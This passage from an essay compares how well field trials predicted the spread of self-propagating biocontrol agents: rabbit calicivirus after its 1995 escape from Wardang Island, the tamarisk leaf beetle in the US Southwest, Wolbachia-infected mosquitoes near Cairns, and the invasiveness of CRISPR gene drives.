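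Evidence from Europe supported the same conclusion. The disease had moved through south-eastern Spain at about 15 kilometres a month, and a study in the Doñana National Park had concluded that insects played no important part in its spread. On the Australian mainland it later spread at more than 50 kilometres a week in spring and autumn, about 14 times as fast as in Spain.

### How the virus reached the mainland

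The virus first leaked on 1 July, when it turned up in a site that staff had not infected. They suspected that a raven had carried scraps of a carcass there. They killed all the rabbits at the affected sites, paused the work until they had checked that the virus had spread no farther, and took more care to keep scavengers away. In an August test, the virus stayed within its site.

Another test began on 13 September. Around 22 September the virus reached two more sites that were supposed to be free of it, and on 29 September staff found a dead rabbit outside the quarantine area. They poisoned rabbits and ripped up burrows there, and searched the nearby mainland. On 12 October a searcher found an infected carcass at Point Pearce, about five kilometres from the pens. South Australia had a plan for this, called Operation Garter, and began killing rabbits around the site. By the end of October,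 people had found dead rabbits near Yunta and Blinman, more than 350 kilometres away.

The plan depended on finding the virus soon after it landed. *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* (Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues, 2014) uses estimates of when the virus reached each place, based partly on how decayed the carcasses were. The estimated date for Point Pearce is about 1 October, 11 days before anyone found the virus there and only two days after staff discovered it outside the island's quarantine area. It may have reached the inland sites by 12 or 13 October, around the day searchers first found it on the mainland.

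The evidence that flies carried the virus is circumstantial but strong. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) reports that insects became more active on the island during warm weather from 18 to 20 September. Blowflies trapped just outside the quarantine area on 24 September tested positive for the virus. According to a wind model, day-flying insects that left the island between 12 and 14 October could have reached Yunta. The virus at Yunta was genetically identical to the island's, while the sample from Point Pearce differed slightly, which suggests that the insects flew directly inland.

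The test on the trapped blowflies could not distinguish live virus from dead. But in later experiments, rabbits became infected after eating the fresh droppings of blowflies that had fed on infected liver. Those flies carried detectable virus for up to nine days. The spread of the virus slowed over the summer while flies and mosquitoes were still plentiful, probably because heat destroys the virus.

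### Approval after the escape

In early November 1995, officials gave up trying to stop the virus. They took submissions from the public in January 1996, and the responsible ministers then unanimously approved a release. In September they lifted the quarantine restrictions. The official releases began at Wagga Wagga, New South Wales, on 9 October 1996, a year after the escape. By then the virus had spread from Queensland to Western Australia, both on its own and with unofficial help, so staff often injected rabbits in places that already had the disease.

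The government had intended to release the virus in 1998, if at all. CSIRO, the national science agency, later admitted that a much bigger discussion about whether to release it would have taken place, but "was just left behind". Ministers could still decide whether to spread the virus more widely, but they could no longer keep Australia free of it. A trial of a self-propagating agent on open ground therefore needs, before it starts, much of the scrutiny that a release would get.

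A government also could not decide for its neighbours. New Zealand had helped to pay for the research, but in July 1997 it declined to use the virus. Within weeks the disease broke out on farms in Central Otago. Farmers then spread it with bait they made from infected rabbits, reportedly in blenders (Effler, 2015, *Australia's War against Rabbits*). The government legalised the practice in September. Myxoma virus had reached Europe in much the same way in 1952, when a French landowner injected two wild rabbits on his estate.

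### Where rabbit numbers fell

Schwensow and colleagues estimated that rabbit numbers fell by 60% nationally, but the effect varied widely by location. At Gum Creek in South Australia's Flinders Ranges, the first epidemic killed over 90% of the rabbits, and numbers stayed below 15% of their former level for at least five years. At Roxby Downs, also in the dry inland, about 3% of the rabbits remained. The virus had little effect in western Sydney and Tasmania. In *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations* (2004), Story, Berman and colleagues recorded changes in rabbit numbers at six Queensland sites after the first outbreak, ranging from a fall of 83% to a rise of 81%.

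The virus generally did best in dry country and worst where it was cool and wet, the opposite of what might have been expected from myxoma, which depends on mosquitoes. This was partly because a harmless relative of the virus was already circulating, mainly in the cooler, wetter districts, and gave rabbits partial, temporary protection. Climate alone does not explain this pattern well, because the disease killed rabbits in large numbers on cold, wet Macquarie Island, where the harmless virus was apparently absent.

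Age also affects how many rabbits die, because those under about five weeks old usually survive infection and then become immune for life. In cool districts the disease can arrive in late spring, when many young are still protected, but in hot districts outbreaks tend to come later, when most have lost that protection. Rabbits are also most numerous in wet country, which makes the effects of climate, crowding and the harmless virus hard to separate.

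The island trial used one dry site with ten rabbits to a pen, so it could not have mapped these differences. A blood survey might have given a rough warning. Researchers found suspicious antibodies in rabbits near Bendigo, Victoria, before the new virus arrived there, and tests on stored blood from New South Wales later showed that such antibodies had been common well before 1991.

### Questions the trials answered correctly

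Both sets of trials were good at measuring what the virus did to an infected rabbit. Bull and Mules exposed 929 wild rabbits to myxomatosis in a small enclosure and saw two recover, a death rate of about 99.7%. Fenner and colleagues considered this the best baseline for predicting deaths in the wild. The 1995 trial showed that the new virus killed rabbits quickly, usually underground.

The tests on other species also proved largely reliable. Bull told the newspaper in 1937 that not even a hare would catch myxomatosis. Hares occasionally do, but it has remained overwhelmingly a disease of rabbits. Scientists tested the second virus on 31 species, including native rodents, marsupials, birds and a lizard, and none became ill. Kiwis developed antibodies, which the researchers attributed to the size of the dose, which was enough to kill 300,000 rabbits.

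The order of the work mattered as much as the results, because scientists finished most of these tests in a secure laboratory before they took the virus to the island. When it escaped, they already had good reason to think it harmless to other animals. Queensland had done nothing comparable before it released the toad. The trial on Wardang Island was still risky, but far less so than a trial of an agent with an unknown host range would have been.

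Losing the rabbits could harm other species indirectly, as it may have harmed the rare butterfly in Britain. Some ecologists feared that hungry cats and foxes would turn to native wildlife. At Roxby Downs, the average cat ate about twice as many vertebrates other than rabbits as before (2.7 per stomach, up from 1.3). But cat numbers fell by about 70%, so the cats together probably ate nearly 40% fewer, and foxes almost vanished. This was only one site, and elsewhere in central Australia neither predator declined detectably.

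In early 1951, an epidemic of encephalitis, a dangerous inflammation of the brain, broke out among people in the region where myxoma virus was spreading among rabbits, and many blamed the virus. Fenner, the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet and the agency's chairman, Ian Clunies Ross, injected themselves with it and came to no harm. This calmed the public, but a test on three healthy men could not have ruled out a rare effect, and by then the virus could no longer be recalled.

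*Domestic European Rabbits Oryctolagus cuniculus*, a 2025 review, says that scientists in Australia must now assess risky new viruses in high-security laboratories before seeking permission to release them, as with a herpesvirus proposed against carp. This makes an escape like the one in 1995 much less likely, but it also moves testing even further from the floods, winds and insects that determined how both rabbit viruses spread. Some of those influences can still be studied indoors. The experiment that showed blowflies could pass on the rabbit virus needed only flies, infected liver and a few caged rabbits, and the Geelong laboratory could have run it before 1995.

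## The tamarisk leaf beetle, released after cage trials in the United States

Biologists can predict the diet of a plant-eating control insect more reliably than almost anything else about it. In 2001, after about ten years of feeding tests and two years in field cages, the US Department of Agriculture released an Asian leaf beetle against tamarisk, an invasive shrub also known as saltcedar. The beetle's diet after release matched the feeding tests. The department had also forecast that the beetle could not establish itself in the parts of the Southwest where an endangered songbird nests in tamarisk, but within a few years it had.

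### How host-range tests work

Host-range tests show which plants an insect can feed and breed on. Testers start with the weed's closest relatives and work outwards to more distant ones. This can miss an unrelated plant with similar chemistry, a risk that *Feeding intensity of insect herbivores is associated more closely with key metabolite profiles* discusses.

In a no-choice test, the tester shuts the insect in with one plant and records whether it feeds, lays eggs and produces young that reach adulthood. This is a fuller version of the old starvation test and can raise the same false alarms. In a choice test, the insect can pick among several plants, which is closer to outdoor conditions. But an insect may ignore a plant while the weed is beside it, then eat that plant once the weed is gone. Successful agents often strip the weed, so testers need both kinds of result. Landcare Research's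 *New insights into predicting non target impacts* explains that plant-eating insects widen their diets during population outbreaks, and that laboratory tests can predict this.

Testers can then work outdoors, enclosing the insect with growing plants in a large mesh cage or letting it choose among plants in an open field. How they arrange the plants can affect the result, according to *Host-Plant Selection Behavior of Ophraella communa*, a paper on a beetle that eats ragweed.

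The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the branch of the department that issues permits for control agents, summarised the tamarisk beetle's test results in *Proposed Program for Control of Saltcedar (Tamarix spp.) in Fourteen States* (2003). Researchers had run 15 tests of 1,852 adults and 3,547 larvae on several tamarisks and 58 other plant species. On tamarisks, 55 to 67% of larvae survived to adulthood, compared with 12% on an Asian relative that does not grow in North America and 1.6% on three species of *Frankenia*, a group of shrubs that includes species native to America. No larvae completed development on the other plants.

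### How often the tests have been right

*How SafIs Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) compiles the fullest record of such forecasts. Of 457 agents released against weeds worldwide by 2008, 60 (13%) went on to attack native or useful plants in the field. The review divides these attacks into 132 cases and compares each with what testers knew before release. The pre-release evidence had pointed to 70 of the cases (53%).

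The evidence gave warning in just over half of the cases (70 of 132), but in 58 of the 62 missed cases nobody had tested the plant. Excluding those, the evidence gave warning in 70 of 74 cases. In one of the other four, a beetle fed on sunflowers after pollen from its usual host landed on them. In another, the moths released came from a different population than the moths tested. None of the four attacks did the plants significant harm.

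Testers have also become better at choosing which plants to test. They predicted 33% of the cases involving agents released from 1961 to 1990, and 70% of those involving agents released from 1991 to 2008. From about 1990, they increasingly included plants native to the country of release in their tests.

Accurate predictions protect plants only if people act on them. In the 1960s, scientists considering a European weevil to control invasive thistles in North America knew that it developed on several kinds of thistle in Europe. From the main group at risk, they tested only one species native to North America, and only to see whether adult weevils would feed on it. The weevil now attacks several native thistles, including one federally listed as threatened. Hinz and colleagues count this as a case where testers could foresee the attack but underestimated its extent.

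Such serious harm seems to be uncommon. In 2000 Robert Pemberton found that 15 of 117 agents released in Hawaii, the continental United States and the Caribbean used native plants, and only one of the 15 used a native plant unrelated to its target. In *What magnitude are observed non-target impacts from weed biocontrol?* (2014), Suckling and Sforza graded the damage 43 agents did to 140 plants and found that significant impacts were rare. Apart from the cactus moth *Cactoblastis* in the Americas, Hinz and colleagues identified only two agents, both thistle weevils, that might shrink populations of a non-target plant.

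These reviews can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and the newest agents have had the least time to cause any. *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants* (2024) repeats the estimate that under 1% of agents may have harmed whole populations, but cites another review arguing that more attacks may go undetected. The counts also leave out safe agents that were rejected. *Successes We May Not Have Had* concludes that American regulators would probably refuse all five successful agents it examines if they were proposed today.

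### The forecast that day length would stop the beetle

Tamarisk came to North America from Eurasia in the 1800s and took over riverbanks across the West. The Department of Agriculture had scheduled the beetle's first release for June 1995, but that March the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the southwestern willow flycatcher as endangered. The bird had lost much of its native habitat, and in parts of Arizona and New Mexico it nested in tamarisk. The Service feared that beetles would kill the tamarisk before willows could replace it.

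The two agencies agreed on a cautious plan, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada described in an order from a later lawsuit, *Center for Biological Diversity et al v. Vilsack et al*. Researchers would keep test sites at least 200 miles (320 kilometres) from tamarisk where flycatchers nested. They would hold the beetles in cages for a year, then watch them in the open for two or three more years before any general release. Caging began at ten sites in 1999, and the first open releases followed in 2001.

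The beetle's seasonal cycle was supposed to be the bird's main protection. As days shorten in late summer, adult beetles stop breeding, drop into the leaf litter and stay dormant until spring. Half of a population goes dormant at what is called the critical day length. *Seasonal Timing of Diapause Induction Limits the Effective Range of Diorhabda elongata* (Bean, Dudley and Keller, 2007) reports a critical day length between 14 hours 50 minutes and 15 hours 8 minutes, depending on temperature.

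Most of the test beetles came from Fukang, China, at 44°N, where days below a certain length signal that winter is coming. Summer days are shorter farther south, so beetles tested there went dormant in midsummer and used up their reserves before spring. Consistent with the laboratory work, this strain did not establish itself in the trials south of about the 38th parallel.

The forecast therefore rested on a known mechanism, laboratory measurements and field evidence, far more than Queensland had for the toad. In the 2003 draft, APHIS wrote that any beetles reaching the flycatcher's tamarisk would "enter premature diapause [dormancy] and fail to establish". It concluded that the programme would not affect the bird.

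In the final version, *Program for Biological Control of Saltcedar (Tamarix spp.) in Thirteen States* (2005), APHIS conceded that the beetle might eventually adapt to the south, but argued that this would not happen quickly because the beetle had only two or three generations a year and spread slowly. Researchers had measured its spread as about 100 metres from the release point in two years and 2.5 kilometres in three.

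Those measurements were a poor basis for assuming slow spread, because the distance grew 25-fold in a single year. *Tamarix Biological Control in North America* (Gaffke, Dudley and colleagues, 2022) describes how males give off a scent that draws beetles into swarms. A swarm moves only 1 to 30 metres at a time while food is plentiful, but once food runs short, beetles can travel from several kilometres to more than 100 in a year. At one Nevada site they stripped about one hectare in 2002 and 100 hectares in 2003. The early measurements came mostly from young colonies that still had plenty of food.

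The tamarisk leaf beetle also reproduces quickly compared with most animals, with two or three generations a year. Between 2001 and 2008, that would amount to 14 to 21 generations on which natural selection could act.

### How the beetle got past the limit

APHIS's estimate covered only the beetles' spread without human help. But in the same 2005 document, the agency noted that people had already taken beetles from an experimental site in Utah and distributed them throughout the state, so it left Utah out of the new programme.

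According to Gaffke and colleagues, the public works department of Washington County, Utah, moved beetles to the Virgin River near St George in 2006. Flycatchers nested in tamarisk along that river. A department employee had given a local talk on the beetle's benefits, and the parties to the lawsuit disputed whether he had also explained how to get round the federal rules. By 2008 the beetles were stripping tamarisk over a wide area.

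The Utah officials probably only hastened the beetle's arrival. The original Utah beetles came from Kazakhstan and the Nevada ones from China. Geneticists later found the Chinese type near the lower Virgin River, so some of the beetles there had come from Nevada by a different route.

The beetles were also changing. UC Santa Barbara's *Tamarisk Biocontrol Efforts Get Evolutionary Boost* describes a study by Dan Bean, Tom Dudley and Peter Dalin, who found that about seven years after the first releases, southern beetles were going dormant about two weeks later in the year. On the Arkansas River in eastern Colorado, beetles went dormant in late July in 2003 but stayed active until mid-August in 2008.

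Bean, Dudley and Dalin (2014), in *Tamarisk biocontrol*, raised beetles from several sites under controlled day lengths and temperatures. Beetles from Delta, Utah, at 39.5°N, still had a critical day length of about 14.6 hours, close to the figure measured soon after the beetle arrived from Asia. Beetles from the southernmost site, at 36.5°N, had a critical day length of 14.28 hours when kept at 30°C. Because the beetles developed under the same conditions, the difference is probably inherited.

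That change of about 19 minutes makes a large difference at 36.5°N. Days there are longer than 14.6 hours for only about three weeks around midsummer, but longer than 14.28 hours for about two months. A beetle with the shorter threshold can therefore keep breeding well into the summer, and its young inherit that threshold.

The day-length limit continued to slow the beetles. Even the adapted ones went dormant about three months before tamarisk lost its leaves, and in 2014 Bean and colleagues gave this as one reason the southern front had slowed near the 36th parallel. But beetles had colonised wildlife refuges along the lower Colorado River by 2018, and they crossed the river's delta in northern Mexico in 2019. They had spread roughly 550 kilometres south from St George in 13 years, an average of over 40 kilometres a year, compared with the original forecast of one or two.

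### The end of the federal programme

The department learned in September 2008 that beetles had reached the flycatcher's protected habitat. In 2009 the Center for Biological Diversity and a local bird society sued, and the department agreed to re-examine the programme. On 15 June 2010 Alan Dowdy, who directed APHIS's work on biological control, ended the programme in a memo, *USDA APHIS PPQ Moratorium for Biological Control of Saltcedar (Tamarix species)*. He cancelled all permits to move the beetles between states or release them, and warned of fines of up to $250,000.

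"They don't stay where you put them," Dowdy told a reporter that month, according to the Coeur d'Alene Press. The department had considered eradicating the beetles but judged that this would be expensive, unlikely to succeed and likely to harm other species. Gaffke and colleagues report that the moratorium had little or no effect on the beetles' natural movement south, but it led to cuts in funding for monitoring them just as they were entering the habitat that mattered most.

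In 2019 Claims Journal reported concern that beetles would become established along the Gila, Salt and San Pedro rivers, which have more flycatcher habitat. By July 2023 people were reporting beetles from the Gila River in southern Arizona, eastern California and northern Texas, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Tamarisk beetle return expected for Oklahoma* (2023). APHIS's notice to landowners, *Moving Tamarisk Leaf Beetles*, describes the flycatcher as endangered and urges landowners not to bring in beetles.

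The extent of the beetles' harm to the bird is much less clear. In one well-known case, they stripped the leaves from a shrub that held a flycatcher nest, and the chicks overheated and never fledged. But some flycatchers on the Virgin River switched to native plants when these were available. Gaffke and colleagues think the overall harm may be modest compared with that from fire, drought and lost river flow. Several of them worked on the beetle programme, so they are not neutral, but a single nest is weak evidence against their view.

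### Did the testing work?

The tests predicted the beetles' diet very well. Gaffke and colleagues found no record of the beetles feeding outside the tamarisk genus in the 20 years after release. Some had eaten alkali heath, a native *Frankenia*, in the laboratory, but they avoided it in the field. They attacked athel, an evergreen tamarisk that people plant for shade, after stripping the shrubs nearby. The athels grew new leaves, often in the same season.

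Laboratory results predicted less accurately how well the beetle would control tamarisk. Researchers routinely reared it on small-flowered tamarisk, where it readily fed and laid eggs. Outdoors, it mostly avoided laying eggs on that species, which is the common tamarisk at many Californian sites.

The flycatcher forecast is harder to excuse, but its defenders can reasonably point out that scientists expected the beetle to evolve and spread south eventually. Gaffke and colleagues say that only the speed surprised these scientists. Land managers were supposed to have time to plant willows before the beetles arrived, and APHIS cited research suggesting that willows could provide nesting habitat within three years of clearing tamarisk.

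The plan would have been sound, but nobody did the planting it depended on. The Fish and Wildlife Service had warned that the beetles might spread faster than expected and had asked for a contingency plan. The department promised to restore habitat if monitoring showed a need. In 2017 the court ruled that the department had failed to adopt a plan to reduce the harm, but rejected the environmental groups' other claims. In 2018 the court gave the department 15 months to take conservation steps.

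The day-length limit also applied only to the northern beetle. Because that beetle failed in the south, scientists brought in three related species suited to shorter days and released about 1.1 million adults in west Texas between 2003 and 2013. These beetles stripped the tamarisk along hundreds of kilometres of riverbank, and some spread into southern New Mexico. Their numbers then collapsed, for reasons nobody has established. Even if the northern beetle had never evolved, its day-length limit could not have kept other tamarisk beetles out of the Southwest.

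The testing therefore succeeded on the question it had studied most thoroughly, but the department relied too heavily on a weaker forecast for the bird's safety. It had measured where the beetle's dormancy timing would stop it in 2001, but not how easily that timing could change. The critical day length is the one at which half the beetles have gone dormant and half are still active, so their timing clearly varied. As with the toads, a breeding experiment could have given some warning, here by using the last beetles to go dormant as parents.

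The beetle may have kept its diet because natural selection favored a new diet less than a longer breeding season. In the south, a beetle that bred for two more weeks could immediately leave more young. A beetle that nibbled willow would have gained little while tamarisk was abundant, and its larvae would still have needed to survive on willow. Selection for a new diet could grow stronger where beetles have stripped the tamarisk, but so far they have moved on or dwindled there.

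## Mosquitoes carrying Wolbachia, and gene drives

In January 2011, researchers began releasing mosquitoes infected with *Wolbachia* at Gordonvale, where Queensland's first cane toads had been released into the river. *Wolbachia* is a self-propagating bacterium that lives inside insect cells. The mosquito, *Aedes aegypti*, spreads the viral disease dengue, and the bacterium largely prevents it from doing so. The researchers tested the infected mosquitoes in cages, then in two isolated towns, and then in open suburbs. They forecast the spread of the bacterium much better than anyone had forecast the spread of the toads, the rabbit viruses or the tamarisk beetle.

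They had a large advantage because a handful of escaped mosquitoes could not start an invasion. The *Wolbachia* strains they used die out wherever too few mosquitoes carry them. A standard gene drive, an engineered piece of DNA that biases its own inheritance, has no such limit.

### Why Wolbachia dies out when it is rare

An infected female passes *Wolbachia* to nearly all her young, while males do not pass it on. If an infected male mates with an uninfected female, her embryos die, an effect biologists call cytoplasmic incompatibility. Infected females can produce young with either kind of male, but uninfected females lose more embryos as infected males become more common.

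The bacterium also harms its host, mainly by making infected females lay fewer eggs. If they lay 25% fewer, uninfected females do better than infected ones when 10% of males are infected, because they lose only 10% of their young, but worse when 40% of males are infected and they lose 40%. The two do equally well when 25% of males are infected. If incompatibility is complete, as it seems to be in this mosquito, the threshold equals the percentage by which infection reduces a female's offspring.

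Turelli and Barton (2017), in *Deploying dengue-suppressing Wolbachia*, use a standard model of this process. In a closed population that mates at random, it gives the infected share in the next generation as:

p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)²]

Here p is the infected share now and s is the fraction of eggs that infection costs a female.

In a hypothetical town with 1,000 adult female mosquitoes after a release, 300 are infected, as is the same share of males. If infection reduces the number of young a female produces by 25%, the infected females produce as many as 225 uninfected ones would. Of the 700 uninfected females, 30% mate with infected males and lose their young, so 490 produce young. The infected share of the next generation is 225 out of 715, or 31.5%. It reaches 53% after six generations and 99% after ten, or about a year in Cairns.

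If only 200 of the 1,000 females are infected, they produce as many young as 150 uninfected females would. Of the 800 uninfected females, 640 produce young, so the infected share falls from 20% to 19% in the next generation. After ten generations it is 6%.

### Two strains in cages

Walker, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *The wMel Wolbachia strain blocks dengue and invades caged Aedes aegypti populations*, compared two strains from fruit flies. wMel is fairly mild, while wMelPop shortens the mosquito's life and blocks dengue even more strongly. To be useful, a strain has to block dengue, and both did. Fourteen days after feeding mosquitoes on infected blood, the researchers found live dengue virus in 29 of 36 pooled saliva samples from mosquitoes without Wolbachia. They found none in 36 pools from wMel carriers crossed with local mosquitoes, or in any of the wMelPop pools.

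They then tried each strain in two large cages that imitated the mosquito's habitat in north Queensland. They started with 65% of the mosquitoes infected and kept adding more, as they would in a real release. The mild strain took over one cage within 30 days and the other within 80. The harsher strain took over one cage in 40 days and reached about 80% in the other after 80 days. Both strains spread faster in the cage where two geckos were eating the mosquitoes, probably because few mosquitoes there lived long enough to suffer the harm that infection does later in life.

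Conditions in the cages helped both strains. Uninfected mosquitoes could not fly in, and the extra infected insects made up a third of all the pupae staff put into the cages. Staff collected the eggs every three days and hatched them in the laboratory, so the eggs never had to survive a dry spell.

In separate measurements, wMelPop females laid about 56% fewer eggs, and far fewer of those eggs were still viable after 12 days. The mild strain had no significant effect on either. Judged by the cage invasions alone, both strains were successful, though one was slower, but the egg tests suggested that only the mild strain would last outdoors.

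### The 2011 releases at Yorkeys Knob and Gordonvale

The first open trial used the wMel strain of Wolbachia in Yorkeys Knob (614 houses) and Gordonvale (668 houses), two communities near Cairns. *Successful establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes populations to suppress dengue transmission* (Hoffmann, Montgomery and colleagues, 2011) describes a long consultation with residents and a permit from the national regulator of pesticides and veterinary medicines. Staff emptied water from containers where mosquitoes might breed. Then, over about ten weeks, they released 141,600 adult mosquitoes at Yorkeys Knob and 157,300 at Gordonvale.

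Staff trapped larvae every two weeks and released extra mosquitoes in blocks where the infection lagged. At Yorkeys Knob, the share of mosquitoes infected rose from 24% in mid-January to 70% at the start of February. It dropped to 38% in mid-February, after a cyclone disrupted the work, and reached 98% by the end of March. At Gordonvale, the share rose more steadily, from 17% in late January to 90% on 18 April, five weeks after the last release. The rise was probably slower there because the resident mosquito population was larger.

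Readings taken during the releases partly reflect how many mosquitoes staff had just released, so they are weak evidence that the bacterium could sustain itself. Later readings are much better evidence, and Schmidt, Barton and colleagues (2017) report in *Local introduction and heterogeneous spatial spread of dengue-suppressing Wolbachia* that the infection had stayed above 90% in both places.

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a testable forecast about the infected mosquitoes they had found outside the release areas, including one nearly two kilometres away and several at Pyramid Estate, a part of Gordonvale across a major highway. They estimated from the data that infection reduced the mosquitoes' fitness by about 20% and that the threshold was below about 30%. They predicted that the infection would not spread further in these places, because uninfected local mosquitoes would far outnumber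 the infected ones.

Four years later, the infection had still not become established at Pyramid Estate. Turelli and Barton report that staff tested 2,689 mosquitoes there up to January 2015 and found an average of about 10.6% infected. Infected mosquitoes evidently kept crossing the road, but never in large enough numbers for the infection to take over. In Turelli and Barton's model, when too few infected mosquitoes arrive for that to happen, the share infected settles at no more than half the threshold. An average of 10.6% therefore implies a threshold of at least 21%, which agrees with the 2011 estimate. If the true threshold is 25%, infected arrivals would have to make up more than about 1.6% of each generation for the infection to take over.

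The nearest houses on either side of the highway are about 100 metres apart, a distance a toad could cross in a night.

### Three release areas in Cairns

Isolated towns are a poor test of spread because the mosquitoes have few places nearby to spread to. In early 2013, staff released wMel mosquitoes in three suburban areas of Cairns surrounded by plenty of suitable housing. The areas covered 0.97, 0.52 and 0.11 square kilometres.

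A release has to cover a large enough area because uninfected mosquitoes keep arriving from outside, and in a small area they can dilute the infection faster than incompatibility builds it up. Turelli and Barton calculated that with a threshold of 30% and 80% of mosquitoes infected at the start, the release radius must be at least about 2.6 times σ, a measure of how far mosquitoes typically disperse in a generation. They took σ to be about 100 metres in Cairns, which gives a minimum area of about 0.21 square kilometres. With a threshold of 20%, the minimum falls to about 0.13 square kilometres.

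They also had a formula for how fast the edge of the infected area should move once it got going:

c = σ(½ − p̂)

Here c is the distance the edge advances per generation and p̂ is the threshold. With σ at 100 metres and a threshold of 30%, the edge advances 20 metres per generation, or about 200 metres a year. At a threshold of 50%, the edge stops advancing.

Schmidt and colleagues followed the three areas for two years. The infection spread about 186 metres a year from the largest area and 110 metres a year from the middle one. In the smallest, the share of mosquitoes infected rose as quickly as in the other two areas to more than 80%, but fell below 70% from September 2013. By the second wet season, 30% or fewer of the mosquitoes caught in several traps inside that area were infected.

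Jiggins (2017), in *The spread of Wolbachia through mosquito populations*, wrote that the experiment had validated the models. That slightly overstates the evidence. Turelli and Barton, who also co-wrote the field study, published their detailed predictions for Cairns in 2017, four years after the releases, although the underlying theory dated from 2011. They had expected the two larger releases to spread but called the smallest one ambiguous. A single collapse cannot establish the minimum area needed for spread, and Schmidt and colleagues say a rigorous test would need several more small releases.

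The speeds also fit only roughly. For the simple formula to match them exactly, a mosquito generation would have to last 46 days in one suburb and 63 in the other, but the researchers had assumed about 36. Allowing for a few mosquitoes that fly unusually far lowers these figures to 32 and 44 days. Even so, the forecast was off by less than a factor of two. The constant-speed forecast for the toads was off by about a factor of two, even after decades of watching them spread.

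The comparison with toads is fairer for explaining why the mosquito forecasts were accurate than for judging how accurate they were. A few infected mosquitoes that travel far ahead cannot speed up the invasion as toads can, because they land among uninfected mosquitoes and their descendants lose the infection. Forecasters therefore needed a good estimate of ordinary movement and could largely ignore rare long journeys, which are hard to measure in a trial.

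When the programme won its first large grant in 2006, it expected *Wolbachia* to spread through mosquitoes much as a natural strain had spread through Californian fruit flies, at about 100 kilometres a year. The mosquito strain moves several hundred times more slowly. The fruit fly strain probably benefits its host even when rare, so it has no threshold to pass before it can spread, and people can carry it to new places by accident. The researchers discovered the difference by releasing the mosquito strain in a few suburbs, before any city had relied on the faster speed to control dengue.

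### The strain that did not last outdoors

Researchers also tested the harsher strain, wMelPop, in the field. *Field evaluation of the establishment potential of wmelpop Wolbachia* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) describes releases at Babinda and Machans Beach, near Cairns, from January 2012, and at Tri Nguyen, a village on an island off central Vietnam, from April 2013.

At all three sites the infected share passed 80% while releases continued. Then it fell:

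| Site | Infected share during releases | After releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Babinda | 70–90% | below 10% by 41 weeks after the first release |
| Machans Beach, first round | above 80% | about 30% |
| Machans Beach, second round | above 90% | about 40%, then a slower decline |
| Tri Nguyen | nearly 90% | below 20% within about 20 weeks |

The threshold explains most of this. Nguyen and colleagues cite estimates that wMelPop needs about 40% of mosquitoes to carry it in the wet season, but 80% or even 90% in the dry season, when eggs may wait weeks for rain and infected ones die. Uninfected mosquitoes probably also moved in. Readings during the releases were high partly because the traps were catching mosquitoes that staff had just released.

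The researchers had expected difficulty because they knew about the eggs. Their cage trial had not included the dry season, much as the 1950 myxoma trials had not included the mosquitoes on the river flats. This time the omission did little harm, because the infection dwindled once the releases stopped. Staff later released the mild strain at the same three sites, and it invaded all of them after a much shorter series of releases.

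The success of wMel in Cairns has been repeated elsewhere, though unevenly. *Scaled deployment of Wolbachia to protect the community from dengue* reports that staff and residents established *Wolbachia* across 66 square kilometres of Townsville, also in Queensland, in 28 months. They released mosquitoes in stages across the city, because an infection spreading outward at 100 or 200 metres a year would have taken decades to cover it. In Niterói, Brazil, the infection was still patchy three years after releases began, according to *Effectiveness of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments in reducing the incidence of dengue*. *Environmental factors influence the local establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* nevertheless cites a 69% fall in dengue there, and a 77% fall in a randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia.

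*Wolbachia* is also hard to remove once it is common. Turelli and Barton say that staff could in principle flood an area with uninfected mosquitoes until the infected share fell below the threshold. They think this is implausible except in small, isolated populations, because the infection would spread back in from surrounding areas. Replacing the strain with another, incompatible one would be more practical, but the mosquitoes would still carry *Wolbachia*.

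### How a gene drive spreads

A gene carried on only one of a pair of chromosomes normally has a 50% chance of reaching each offspring, and a gene drive raises those odds. The best-known kind, a homing drive, uses CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. In an animal that inherits the drive from one parent, the drive cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across, so most of the animal's eggs or sperm carry it. More than 90% of the offspring can then inherit it, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026).

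Some gene drives are meant to shrink a pest population, for example by making females infertile, and others to alter it, for example by making mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. *Harnessing Wolbachia cytoplasmic incompatibility alleles for confined gene drive* notes that either kind can spread through a population even if it harms the animals that carry it.

A rough calculation shows why a homing drive can spread from a single carrier. Suppose carriers pass the drive to 90% of their young and leave 20% fewer young than other mosquitoes. In a stable population each mosquito leaves two surviving offspring on average, so a carrier leaves 1.6, and 1.44 of those carry the drive. While the drive is rare, the number of carriers grows by 44% every generation, so the drive would go from one mosquito in 100,000 to one in ten in about 25 generations. *Wolbachia* that reduced offspring by the same 20%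 would spread only once more than 20% of mosquitoes carried it. This drive could reduce offspring by up to 44% and still spread from a single carrier.

A very small number of carriers could die out by chance. If the number of surviving young varied at random around the average, a single escaped carrier would found a lasting line about 54% of the time, and ten carriers would almost certainly found one. Real mosquitoes vary more, since most die before breeding and a few leave many young, so the chance per escaped mosquito would be lower. But repeated escapes would add to the risk, whereas four years of arrivals at Pyramid Estate had no lasting effect.

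The main natural obstacle to gene drives is resistance. Sometimes a cell repairs the cut by joining the ends badly, which changes the sequence so that the drive can no longer cut it, and descendants that inherit the changed sequence are immune. Some researchers had suggested that this would stop drives from spreading effectively in the wild.

Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, tested that idea for drives meant to alter populations, using models based on the measured performance of existing drives. Resistance prevented a drive from taking over a large population completely, but even the least effective drives were likely to be highly invasive. In the models, a small release often invaded the local population and then others linked to it by very little migration. A drive could therefore reach several countries even if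 too many mosquitoes became resistant for it to work as intended.

### Can a drive be tested in stages?

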